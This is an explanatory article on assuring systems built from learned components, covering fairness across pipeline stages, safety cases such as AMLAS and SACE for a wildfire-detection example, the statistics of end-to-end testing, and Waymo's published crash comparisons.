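Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them with a probability of 0.5. The shop sells household goods, which Ana is much more likely to want, so it bids for her with a probability of 0.8 and for Ben with a probability of 0.2. Each advertiser treats people who are similar for its own purpose in the same way. But the job advertisement appears only if the employer bids and the shop does not:

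- Ana: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10
- Ben: 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40

Ben is four times as likely to see it, although the two are equally qualified. An audit of the employer's system alone would find nothing wrong.

In contract terms, the employer's fairness depended on an unstated assumption that a bid would be equally likely to succeed for everyone. Dwork and Ilvento's solution makes that assumption true. The website first picks one of the advertisers at random, regardless of who is visiting, and only that advertiser decides whether to show its advertisement. If each advertiser is picked half the time, Ana and Ben each have a 25% chance of seeing the job advertisement. But the shop then reaches Ana only 40% of the time instead of 80%.

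Stages in a sequence can have the same problem. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) identifies assumptions under which multiplying a fairness factor for each stage gives the fairness of a whole hiring process. But it warns that a later stage cannot necessarily repair an unfair first one. If only one or two people from a minority get interviews, even hiring them all will not make the whole process fair.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, found that without such assumptions, even a pipeline of two fair stages can be unfair to any degree. For example, a company might choose a team fairly and later promote the team's best performer, but a person's chance of promotion then depends on who else is on the team. They concluded that the designers of different stages cannot work entirely independently. They also found ways to design the first stage that leave later designers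 some freedom, so a company does not have to settle its promotion rule before it chooses the team.

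## How is a safety case built for a system of learned components?

Engineers can prove some properties of a pipeline, for example that every crew has had enough rest. For others, such as whether the detector recognises smoke, they have only test results. A safety case combines both kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards and regulations require safety cases in fields including nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control.

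### The parts of a safety case

| Part | What it is | Example from the wildfire watch |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that someone has to support | For at least 95% of fires whose smoke a camera can see, a suitable crew gets an order within 10 minutes |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | These cameras, this region, these versions of the software |
| Argument | The reasoning that links the evidence to the claim | Each component meets its contract, and the contracts fit together |
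| Evidence | Test results, proofs, reviews and records | The detector found 970 of 1,000 smoke images |
| Defeater | A reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it | The selector's test file contains no alarms at dusk |

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. The main claim stands at the top and splits into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence. The main claim in the table could split into these:

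- The detector meets its contract.
- The selector meets its contract.
- The assigner meets its contract.
- The contracts cover everything that the components take for granted about each other.
- The contracts' assumptions hold in real use, and someone will notice if they stop holding.

Each supplier can support the claim about its own component, but it can't show that the contracts are complete or that their assumptions hold in use, because it sees only its own side of each interface. Suppose the detector's makers stamp every alarm with the time the image reached their server, but the selector's makers assume the stamp is the time the camera took the picture. If a slow network delays a picture by 20 minutes, the selector treats it as new. Both components may still meet their contracts, because neither contract specifies what the stamp means.

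Evidence that the contracts are complete can only be indirect. The integrator can have the two teams review the interface, look for hazards and run the components together, but it can't prove that nothing is missing. The best it can do is record each defeater that anyone thinks of and show how it addressed each one.

### A case for one learned component

The best-developed method for a single component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports a total of 34 items of evidence.

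Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, used AMLAS for a neural network that would find fires from small satellites and send text alerts to the ground. They describe the result as the first fully developed safety case for a learned component. Its stages went as follows:

1. **Scope.** They described the satellites and the region, Oregon, and listed the system's safety requirements that applied to the network. It had to place fires within 200 metres, identify 95% of the active fires in its images and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month.
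2. **Requirements for the model.** They turned these into quantities that they could measure in an image. The 200 metres became a limit of six pixels, or 180 metres, on how far the predicted outline could extend beyond the real fire. Performance had to hold across a list of land types, fire sizes, cloud levels and seasons.
3. **Data.** They set requirements for how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the images had to be. Most of the development images came from South America in 2018.
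4. **Training.** They recorded their design choices and tested candidate models. On 1,000 image tiles, the chosen model missed 8 fires and raised no false alarms.
5. **Verification.** A separate organisation collected difficult images from places such as New Zealand, North Dakota and Tokyo, and did not tell the developers which ones contained fires.
6. **Deployment.** This stage checks that the model still works on its real hardware, inside the larger system. The satellites had not flown, so the team simulated passes over Oregon.

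The model raised no false alarms in the developers' own test, but in the separate verification it raised many in every urban image from the other organisation. The training labels may explain the difference. Hawkins and colleagues had warned that intense heat in towns could be wrongly labelled as fire, and a test that uses the same labels would count such false alarms as correct. They concluded that the safety case should state that the model is unsuitable for urban areas.

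The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The limit of 52 a month is the average for NASA's existing alert service across the whole United States, and Oregon has less than 3% of the country's land. In the simulation, the team counted 0, 27 or 96 false alarms, depending on how strictly they judged doubtful pixels. The strictest count is nearly twice the limit, though the team wrote that it "marginally missed" it. The counts also appear to come from a single satellite pass rather than a month of passes. At 27 false alarms a pass, two passes would exceed the monthly limit.

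### What AMLAS takes as given

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the original description of the method, lists the system's safety requirements as an input. The safety case then records an assumption that an earlier process identified them correctly. If that process overlooked a hazard, an engineer can complete all six stages without finding it.

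One requirement for the satellite system, for example, was to inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. Hawkins and colleagues did not assign this to the network, because it depended mainly on how often a satellite passed over and how fast it could send an alert. That seems reasonable, but they also excluded night images and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres from the network's scope. Meeting the three-hour limit for a fire that starts after sunset would therefore require some other means of detection. The network's safety case can't show whether one exists. The safety case for the whole system would have to show that, and their paper leaves it out.

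As with TaxiNet, a component's requirement can depend on how a later component behaves. Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a stop sign detector that is allowed to report a sign that isn't there in up to 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that allows a false stop sign about every three seconds. The car is safe only if its decision software waits until several frames show a sign before braking. If another team makes that software react faster, the 1% limit may become dangerous.

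Paterson and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They leave system-level testing outside AMLAS and say that engineers must combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system.

### Where the system's requirements come from

York's guidance for the wider system is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), revised in July 2026. Engineers who follow SACE first define where and in what conditions the system will operate. They then look for situations in which it could cause harm, and write a "safe operating concept" that sets out what the system must do to prevent that harm. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also argues for assuring the whole system.

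They then pass the requirements down one level at a time, from the system to its subsystems and then to individual components. At each level, they have to explain why the new requirements preserve the intent of the ones above, not just link the two in a table. For example, the fire agency wants to protect people and houses, but a requirement that the selector keep 95% of real fires would count every fire equally, as the detector's recall does. The SACE guidance warns that such "semantic gaps" can be especially large in autonomous systems.

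In a further stage, engineers look for failures that the design itself introduces, because a system that meets every listed requirement may still do something dangerous. They apply prompts such as "less", "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" to each part of the design. For the wildfire watch, the last prompt might lead them to ask what happens if the selector reports a fire at a real farm on the wrong side of a ridge. The assigner would accept the location, and a crew would drive to the wrong valley.

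SACE also relies on a definition of "sufficiently safe" from elsewhere, and it doesn't cover the additional risks when several autonomous systems work together. Its main claim is that the system is safe throughout its operational life, but all of SACE's activities take place before the system goes into service. An agency that completed every stage would still need a way to find out whether the claim stayed true.

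### Parts that suppliers assure separately

Integrators usually write only part of a safety case. In a modular safety case, each supplier provides a module, which is the part of the argument about its own component. The supplier states which claims others may rely on and under what assumptions. Safety contracts use assume-guarantee reasoning to record which claim in one module supports which assumption in another. When one component changes, the integrator can replace its module and recheck its contracts without rewriting the rest of the case.

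Suppliers often build a part before they know which system it will go into. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use, develops the part to meet them and passes the assumptions on with the part. The integrator must check every assumption against the real vehicle. If one is false, the integrator has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference does no harm.

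A company that sells its selector to many fire agencies is in the same position. The integrator's check might look like this:

| The supplier's assumption | What the integrator finds | What the integrator does |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms arrive in daylight | The detector raises alarms at any hour | Has the selector tested at dusk and at night before using it then |
| At most 500 alarms a day | More than 8,000 on a clear day | Has the detector's threshold changed and both components retested |
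| The map of houses is less than a year old | The agency updates it every January | Accepts the assumption and sets a yearly reminder |

The canyon fire happened because nobody carried out the check in the top row.

The assumptions can also be right for the supplier's part but wrong for the system. If a bought-in component can't meet the requirements that engineers derived for it, SACE allows them to redesign the system around the component's limits and give it easier requirements. This is sensible if they add another safeguard, such as a second sensor. Simply lowering the requirement until the component passes would be dangerous, so SACE requires them to trace every change back to the system's original requirements.

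Current vehicle standards divide the work in a similar way. ISO 26262 makes a safety case mandatory, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), but the standard was written for conventional electronics and software. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI in vehicles, and Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS helped inform it. Like AMLAS, it starts from safety requirements that vehicle-level engineers assign to the AI system, so the AI developers depend on those engineers to get the integration right. A company that followed only ISO/PAS 8800 could produce good evidence about a perception system and still have no argument that the car was safe. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, asks for a safety case for the complete product.

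### Can software combine the evidence?

Engineers may update a learned component every week, and no team can rewrite a long safety case that often. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes storing each piece of evidence as a machine-readable record. Each record names a property, such as resistance to a type of attack, and gives its value, how the developers measured it, the conditions, and a link to the logs. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the model or dataset, so nobody can attach an old result to a new version unnoticed.

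Zhao then defines three types of rule for combining records:

- **Propagation** works out a new value when developers change something. If 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate gain 2,000 that are 80% accurate, the new value is (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.
- **Aggregation** combines components that work side by side. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6.
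- **Dependency** makes one claim conditional on others. A chatbot counts as "truthful" only if its documents are accurate and it retrieves the right ones often enough.

When something changes, the software rechecks only the records that depend on it, and it can block a release that breaks the developers' policy. This would be useful for the wildfire watch, where a new version of the detector should automatically trigger a recheck of the selector's old test results.

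The hard part is choosing the rules, which Zhao leaves to the user. In the document example, 92% is correct as an average over documents, but users don't ask about every document equally often. If half of their questions concern the new documents, the accuracy they see is 87.5%. The "cautious" voting rule isn't always cautious either. Suppose three models are each right on 60% of questions. If all three are right on the same 40% of questions, and exactly one is right on each of the rest, a majority vote is right only 40% of the time.

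A more basic problem with the rule for truthfulness is that a chatbot can retrieve an accurate document and then misreport it. The documents and the retrieval would both pass their checks, and the failure would occur where one component hands over to the other. Under the formula, passing both checks is necessary for a chatbot to be truthful, but the release policy treats it as sufficient.

Zhao's evaluation is a single worked example with invented figures. In one part, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5% because users have moved on to topics that its documents don't cover well. The system alerts the engineers and automatically restores the previous version. But the older version probably wouldn't have better information on the new topics, so the rollback might not help. Zhao says the approach works best for evidence that is certain and easy to measure, and suggests adding signed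 expert reviews for matters that can't be quantified, which include whether the contracts are complete.

### Do safety cases create false confidence?

People who have to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among published criticisms of safety cases. Others are that engineers get too little guidance on building a good argument, that safety cases express uncertainty badly, and that their value depends on the surrounding regulatory culture. A related worry is that companies will treat the case as paperwork to finish before a deadline.

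This happened with the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The satellite case is a much milder example. Its evidence was public and its failures were reported, but its conclusion about false alarms was still more positive than the numbers justified.

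Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers should look for reasons the case might be wrong. They can record these reasons, called defeaters, and leave each one open until someone answers it. They can also have outsiders review the argument, and update it with what they learn from operation. There is some evidence that such checks work. The separate organisation's images exposed the satellite model's failure in towns, which the developers' tests had missed. Paterson and colleagues also describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Once it was in use, its users found that it could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this hazard, and the team then revisited the analysis.

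These examples show that particular checks found particular problems, but not that systems with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar systems without them. Quality control also seems to be uncommon. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* reports a "notable absence" of it in the literature on security cases, which have the same structure. The Nimrod is a good reason not to accept a safety case on trust, but a safety case is still worth writing because it gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. For example, a reviewer can compare 96 with 52 if both numbers are in the document.

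### Who owns each claim?

A safety case can divide responsibility for assurance claim by claim, so that each claim has an owner who must support it with evidence and keep it true. techUK (2026), a British technology trade body, recommends maps of responsibility that cover suppliers, integrators, deployers and operators and match "the technical reality of who can change what". Without them, it warns, responsibility becomes implicit and evidence is lost between organisations.

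For the wildfire watch, the map might look like this:

| Claim | Owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The selector meets its contract when its assumptions hold | Selector's supplier | It can test and change the selector |
| The supplier has listed every assumption it knows of | Selector's supplier | Nobody else knows how it built and tested the selector |
| The assumptions are true of this detector's alarms | Integrator | It has access to both components |
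| The contracts cover everything that passes between components | Integrator | It designed the connections |
| Ten minutes and 95% are good enough | Fire agency | It knows the villages and answers to them |
| Cameras, maps and staffing stay as the case assumes | Fire agency | It runs them every day |
| An update has not broken the argument | Integrator, once the supplier has announced the update | It can rerun the tests of the joined components |

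Some claims are hard to assign because the organisation that must keep them true lacks the power to do so. Suppose the safety case assumes that a dispatcher reviews every alarm that the selector drops. The agency seems the natural owner of this claim because it employs the dispatcher, but the selector drops several hundred alarms a night, and only its supplier can reduce that number. The agency should refuse to own the claim until the integrator has shown that a dispatcher can review them all, because otherwise the case may depend on work that nobody can do.

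Limits on use raise the same problem. The satellite model's developers can state that it is unsuitable for towns, but that statement won't stop the model from issuing alerts there. The integrator has to make the software discard or mark alerts from urban areas, and the fire service has to make sure that towns are monitored some other way.

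## Can end-to-end testing replace guarantees about components?

A safety case for the wildfire watch requires contracts, evidence from three suppliers and an argument that nobody has overlooked anything at the interfaces. The fire agency might prefer an end-to-end test, which runs the whole pipeline and checks only the final result. The agency could replay camera recordings of past fires, or light small controlled burns, and check whether the pipeline's orders would send the right crews.

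Such a test can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for. In the time-stamp example, both components could meet their contracts while the selector treated a 20-minute-old picture as new. A replay over a slow network would produce a late order, which the tester would notice even without having thought about time stamps. Calculations based on the parts can easily miss this problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that these calculations usually take their model of the system from its design. The calculations assume that the parts interact as the designer planned, and they leave out whatever the specification omits.

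Errors that do no harm also don't count as failures in an end-to-end test. If the detector misplaces a fire by 100 metres and the right crew still arrives, the pipeline passes. The main difficulty with end-to-end testing is that it takes many trials to show that failures are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a pipeline fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent and represent real use. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how many trials would expose such a pipeline 95% of the time, set this chance to 5%:

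(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. By the same approximation, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the wildfire watch handles 300 test fires correctly, its failure rate is probably below 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

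"95% confidence" here means that a pipeline with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

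Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for harder questions, and for injuries as well as deaths.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

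Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes so long because the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of such cars before their release.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Requirements for aircraft computers are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA, considers a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion 10-hour flights. On average, one copy would run for more than 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

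Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no other knowledge should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the chance of running for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running without failure for another 1,000. An engineer would have to observe a billion hours without failure to have the same confidence in the next billion.

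Fixing faults during the test doesn't solve this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military control system for which the ratio of total testing time to the expected time to the next failure was 22 after 40 failures and 70 after 130.

*"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, published in 2011, maintains that the limits still hold but objects to readers taking a fixed number from the earlier work, since how much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Some requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

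### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three treats a well-designed car and a careless prototype alike. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let an assessor include evidence from before the road test, but in a cautious way. The assessor states only the probability θ that the car's failure rate is at or below some ambitious target ε. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption that fits this statement. With no failures in n miles, it assumes that a good car only just meets the target and a bad one is only just worse than the required rate p. The probability that the car meets the requirement is then at least

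θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Take p as the human fatality rate and ε as one hundredth of it. Solving the formula for a final probability of 95% gives these distances:

| Probability, before the road test, that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

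Earlier evidence can therefore reduce the driving needed by three-quarters, but only if the assessor is already 90% sure of a much stronger claim than the one being tested. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure of that stronger claim, the reduction is almost zero.

Starting at 90% is hard to justify. One possible basis is the record of earlier products from the same development process. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula by which a person who has seen n successes in n attempts, and knows nothing else, should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight comparable cars, all known to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

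Evidence about components is more promising. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that a car could have a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings it to a stop, which engineers could verify by conventional methods. Confidence in that subsystem could then support confidence in the whole car, and an assessor who used this argument would need fewer miles of end-to-end testing.

### Does testing the parts separately save work?

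Suppose the wildfire watch is allowed to fail on at most one fire in a million. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this limit would take 3 million end-to-end trials without a failure. No region has that many fires, so testers may want to test the three stages separately.

Testing each stage of a chain separately takes more trials. By the additive error bound, the pipeline meets the target if each of its three stages fails at most once in 3 million trials. Each supplier needs 9 million trials without a failure to show this, or 27 million in total. Even then, a stage that fails too often has up to a 5% chance of passing its test, so the confidence that all three stages meet their limits may be as low as 85%. Raising it to 95% would take about 12 million trials per stage.

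An integrator with all the raw results can do better by analysing them together. If the stages fail at rates q₁, q₂ and q₃, the chance of n clean trials of each is about

e^(−n(q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

Three million clean trials of each stage are then enough to show that the three rates add up to less than one in a million. But three million end-to-end trials also run every stage three million times, and they give each stage its real inputs, which separate tests have to imitate.

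The arithmetic is different for redundant parts, where the system fails only if all of them do. Suppose the agency has two detection channels, cameras and satellites, and either can raise the alarm. Showing that a channel misses at most one fire in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a miss. If the channels fail independently, both miss at most one fire in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). The agency would far exceed its detection target with 60,000 trials instead of 3 million.

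| Clean trials | Failure rate that they support | Joint confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million of the whole pipeline | 1 in a million | 95% |
| 9 million of each of three stages in a chain, judged separately | 1 in a million | At least 85% |
| 3 million of each of three stages in a chain, judged together | 1 in a million | 95% |
| 30,000 of each of two redundant channels, if they fail independently | 1 in 100 million | At least 90% |
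| 30,000 of each of two redundant channels, without that assumption | 1 in 10,000 | At least 90% |

Testing redundant channels separately takes fewer trials only if the channels fail independently. If thick cloud hides smoke from both the cameras and the satellites, when one channel misses a fire, the other probably will too. For two channels that each miss one fire in 10,000 to reach a joint miss rate of one in a million, the second must miss no more than 1% of the fires that the first misses. Checking this requires testing the second channel on 300 fires that the first missed, without the second missing any. Since the first channel misses only one fire in 10,000, collecting those 300 takes 3 million trials, the same number as the end-to-end test.

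Butler and Finelli make this argument in general form and show how easily a long test can mislead. Three versions of a program might vote on every answer, with each version failing about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is instead once in 10 million hours, more than 300 times higher, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might take this as evidence of independence.

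Programs written separately for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Redundancy still improved reliability in such experiments, but by much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

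Breaking a system into parts therefore saves trials when the parts are redundant and there is good reason to think they fail independently. In a chain, it saves no trials but may save money, because a computer can run the assigner on millions of invented fires overnight, while one controlled burn takes a crew all day. Proofs can also replace some testing.

### What a clean record leaves out

The rule of three requires trials that match the operational profile, meaning the situations the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose the wildfire watch passes 3,000 trials, of which only 30 (1%) involve fires at dusk. This supports an overall failure rate below 0.1%, but the failure rate at dusk could be as high as 10%. In a region where half of all fires start at dusk, the same pipeline could therefore fail 5% of the time.

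Evidence gathered in one setting still counts in a new one, but for much less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops a cautious method for carrying it over. In its example, a self-driving system moves to an easier setting, where adverse situations make up 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. Even so, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting replaced only about 120 in the new one.

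Changing a component has a similar effect. If the agency installs a new detector, its 3,000 clean trials are evidence about a pipeline that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to the harm it might do. They saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except by running the software for a long time. Contracts avoid some of this loss, because the evidence for the other two stages remains valid.

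A long test can also miss rare failures. A fault that causes one fire response in 10,000 to fail has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 trials. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Some rare failures are also much worse than average. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after a sequence of events that ordinary test driving would hardly ever produce.

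Finally, an end-to-end test doesn't locate faults. If no crew goes to a fire, the agency still has to find out why, by oracle substitution or some other method. A pipeline can also pass the test despite a fault. For example, the detector may report plume areas at twice their true size, and the selector may have learned to halve them.

### Can simulation and careful release fill the gaps?

Engineers have ways to reduce each of these problems. Simulation lets them test rare situations often and at low cost. Zhao, Salako and colleagues report that by 2020 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that testing the complete system may be feasible where engineers can automate the tests or trust a realistic simulation.

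Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests possible, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out the conditions in which the wildfire watch fails. Only comparing the simulator with real fires could reduce that chance. A billion clean runs would not, because every run would leave out the same conditions.

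Staged release tests the system in real conditions but exposes fewer people at first. The agency might start with one valley, keep its human dispatchers in charge there, and expand if nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend pilot projects, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. Such a trial may still cause harm. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate below p takes 3/p trials, and a system that fails at exactly that rate would fail three times on average during them. These failures may be acceptable for robotaxis, since human drivers would cause about as many deaths over the same distance, but they are harder to justify if the system creates a new danger.

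After each change, engineers can also run regression tests, which repeat old trials to check that the system still passes them. These tests are good at catching the return of a known fault. But engineers choose the trials because they were difficult or because something once went wrong, so the trials are not a representative sample of use. The developers may also have tuned the system to them. Passing 3,000 regression tests therefore does not show that the failure rate in use is below 0.1%.

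Monitoring is the best remedy for a changed operational profile, because it measures the system in the conditions where people rely on it. It works only if someone finds out about the failures. A crew soon discovers a false alarm when it finds no fire, but if the selector drops a real alarm and a passer-by later reports the fire, the agency may never connect the two. Monitoring also detects a failure after the harm has begun, so it suits frequent, minor failures better than rare disasters.

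### What 271 million miles of robotaxi driving show

Waymo has published the largest body of end-to-end evidence discussed here. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
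|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles on similar roads. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That estimate is uncertain, but without this adjustment the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

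The gap is probably too large for these choices to explain. The results have also been stable. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in Waymo's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, and are now 93% less frequent. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of newer cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

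Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large benefit. WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) attributes the finding to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, but in Waymo's own data, injury crashes there were 84% below the human rate.

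There is less evidence about the worst crashes. The 95% reduction is based on about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and leaves a crash out of the category if it can't get the report in time, so a few missing reports could change the percentage noticeably. In three cities, Waymo had no such crashes and reports a 100% reduction. The rule of three is a better guide to how strong the evidence from those cities is.

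| City | Miles without a serious crash | Upper limit for Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

On this measure, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles and probably safer in Austin. They have had no serious crashes in Atlanta so far. That doesn't rule out a higher rate there than human drivers have, but the cars' record elsewhere makes a higher rate unlikely.

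Waymo's cars have now driven close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this doesn't show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. That distance is enough only if nobody dies, and it is based on a national death rate that includes freeways. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

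The comparison is also limited to surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, and it does not adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to the cars' use of pre-mapped urban roads. The human rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so the results show an improvement over current traffic but not necessarily over a sober, attentive driver.

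The most important limit for questions about components is that Waymo's crash data combines all its software versions. Suppose the latest version has driven 5 million miles without a serious crash. On that evidence alone, its serious-crash rate could be as high as 0.6 per million miles, almost three times the human rate. The long record shows that Waymo's way of developing and releasing software has worked so far, which is a good reason to expect the next version to be safe, but it can't rule out a new fault in that version. Waymo instead evaluates each version before release, using a safety case, and treats the crash data as a later check on whether this process works.

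### One network or several components?

Some developers try to avoid the problem of joining components by using fewer of them. A modular driving system has separate components for perception, prediction and planning, as Uber's test car did. A single-network system learns to turn camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla and the British company Wayve are prominent supporters of this approach. Engineers often call it "end-to-end driving", but they can run end-to-end tests on either design.

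Supporters of a single network argue that it has no hand-made interface where information can be lost, and that training improves the final result instead of each component's score. Both problems occur in practice when components are chained. Bu and colleagues' chains of language-model calls lost much of their accuracy at the interfaces, and Wu and colleagues' better distance model made car detection worse.

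Neither experiment compared a modular car with a single-network car. Bu and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by improving the interfaces. A single network that learns from recorded drives could have the same problem as Zhu and colleagues' planner, which drove worse after training that raised its score.

Supporters of modular systems argue that people can inspect, test and correct what passes between the components. The Uber investigation is strong evidence for this, because investigators could see how the car's changing labels for the pedestrian had led to its error. If the car had used a single network, they might have had only the camera images and the late braking to work from, and an engineer could not have substituted the correct label to test whether the car would then have stopped. Contracts between components also limit what a team has to retest after an update, whereas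 retraining a single network could change its behaviour in any situation.

Modular design does not by itself reduce the amount of road testing a self-driving car needs. A chain of perception, prediction and planning components needs as many failure-free miles as a single network to support the same claimed failure rate. Engineers can reduce that number only if they add redundancy or have strong evidence from before the road test, and both are possible with a single-network car. For example, engineers could add a simple radar-based brake that can stop the car regardless of the network's output, and verify it separately.

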